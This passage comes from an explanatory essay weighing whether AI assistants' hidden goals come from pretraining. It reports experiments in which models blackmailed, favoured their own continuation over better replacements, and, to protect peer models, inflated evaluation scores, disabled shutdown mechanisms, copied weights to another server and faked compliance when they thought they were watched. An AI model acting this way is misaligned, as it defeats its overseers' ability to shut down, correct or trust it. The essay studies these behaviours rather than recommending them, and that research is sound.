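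This is stronger evidence for the influence of pretraining than a test on a finished assistant would be, because the comparison started from a base model and added little to it before testing. It doesn't quite establish where the blackmail came from, since the good examples might have suppressed behaviour that came from somewhere else. The researchers also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in it wasn't named Claude. That fits the idea that the model was continuing a story about some AI, and is hard to explain by a fixed drive that the network would pursue under any name.

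Marks and colleagues leave open whether characters account for all of an assistant's goals. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking, and the network learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The switching would help hold the user's attention even if no character cared about doing so. This would be a hidden goal in the network, but it would come from later training, not pretraining.

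Some evidence counts against a more powerful agent behind the characters. When given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated them as part of a programming file and continued the file. Marks and colleagues find that outside conversations, models with further training usually behave much like base models and show no sign of a coherent goal. They set aside the more extreme possibility that a base model is already an agent using its predictions for its own ends. An agent that stayed inactive in ordinary situations would also produce these results.

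### Self-preservation with the same pretraining

Comparing models that share a base model helps to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, none of them base models, on 1,000 decisions about replacing one AI system with another. Each model faced every decision twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The systems' test scores were the same both times, and the replacement's were always better on average. The researchers counted how often a model favoured whichever system's role it had been given.

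The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. Two versions of Qwen3-30B had the same base model, so pretraining cannot explain why the one trained to follow instructions scored 76.6 per cent and the one trained to reason at length scored 33.2 per cent. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, switching off extended reasoning raised the rate from 41.6 to 85.6 per cent without any new training.

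A model could score 100 per cent on this measure without caring about its own survival, by arguing for whichever side the prompt assigned it, as a barrister argues for whoever hired them. Migliarini and colleagues also found that the rate fell when they described the replacement as a continuation of the same system and rose when they described it as a competitor. The models may therefore have been playing the role in the prompt. The results do show that later training can greatly strengthen or weaken such behaviour, whatever its source.

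### Models that protect other models

Bengio's main example of an inherited human drive is peer preservation, which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz reported in 2026. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* covers eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which had training beyond next-token prediction. Kahn (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. A model working for a fictional company had to assess another model or manage the files that contained it. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the first model to prevent this, but it could learn from the company's documents how the two had worked together.

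The models inflated scores, disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied the other model's files to a different server. Some also pretended to comply when they thought people were monitoring them. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had a good history with. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's files in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process.

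This behaviour looks human and has no obvious use to the AI, so Bengio thinks pretraining is still "a big part" of where such hidden goals come from, he told 80,000 Hours. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues write more cautiously that imitating human text "plausibly" leads a model to imitate human drives.

A competing explanation is later training, in which developers teach assistants to avoid harm. A model might extend that lesson to other AI systems. The researchers themselves suggested "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", according to Fortune (2026). Claude Haiku's objections fit this explanation well. Kahn also points out that Anthropic's written principles for Claude include an instruction not to help harm others and a commitment that the company will try to preserve old models. Those principles don't require Claude to protect other AI systems, but they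 could lead it to see deletion as a harm.

Bengio's argument assumes that people protect others like themselves. When Kahn spoke to Dawn Song, who led the research, her team had not yet tested whether models would also protect a human employee from being fired. A later replication with four models found no significant difference between how they treated a human employee and an AI peer. This counts against a special loyalty among machines. It fits the broader idea that models imitate how people treat colleagues, but it fits equally well the idea that they learned to avoid harm in general.

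The prompt also matters. Kahn reports that a Google DeepMind team traced earlier cases of self-preservation largely to instructions that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, the risk of scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. Song told Kahn that the peer experiments used no such language, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to them. But those prompts supplied other cues, such as a history of friendly cooperation, and models protected peers more when the history was better. They also gave uncooperative peers some protection, so friendliness cannot be the whole explanation.

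Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of trials when it was alone and in 31 per cent when a peer was present. A constant drive to survive doesn't easily explain this difference, because the network was the same in both cases and only the situation changed. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if it shut down, which sounds more like a character in a story about friendship than an agent protecting itself for practical reasons. A person's drives also depend on circumstances, so this doesn't refute Bengio, but it suggests that the aim belongs to a simulated agent evoked by the prompt rather than being fixed in the network.

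The researchers make no claim about motives. *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the research centre Berkeley RDI, describes peer preservation as a label for observed behaviour. Co-author Yujin Potter wrote, in a post quoted by Axios, that the team was "describing the outcome, not claiming an intrinsic motive". Song told Kahn that they did not know why the models behaved this way. The possible causes they list include role-play, patterns in the training data, overgeneralised safety training and a genuine motive to preserve others.

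No one has measured peer preservation in a base model. The replication included a test of where the behaviour begins in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, but the base model could not use the software tools the test required. The combined rate of misconduct stayed roughly constant from the end of the first stage after pretraining to the finished model. The behaviour was therefore present before the later stages, but it could have come from pretraining or from that first stage.

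Bengio's inference is plausible, and the experiments with stories about AI strengthen it by showing that pretraining text can shape how an assistant behaves much later. They also suggest that some of the relevant patterns come from writing about machines, not from human drives in general. To distinguish these sources, researchers could pretrain one model without stories about loyal or rebellious machines and another without accounts of people protecting their colleagues, then give both the same further training and the same peer to assess. Tice and colleagues' models are too weak for tests that involve operating software, so researchers would need to pretrain larger ones.
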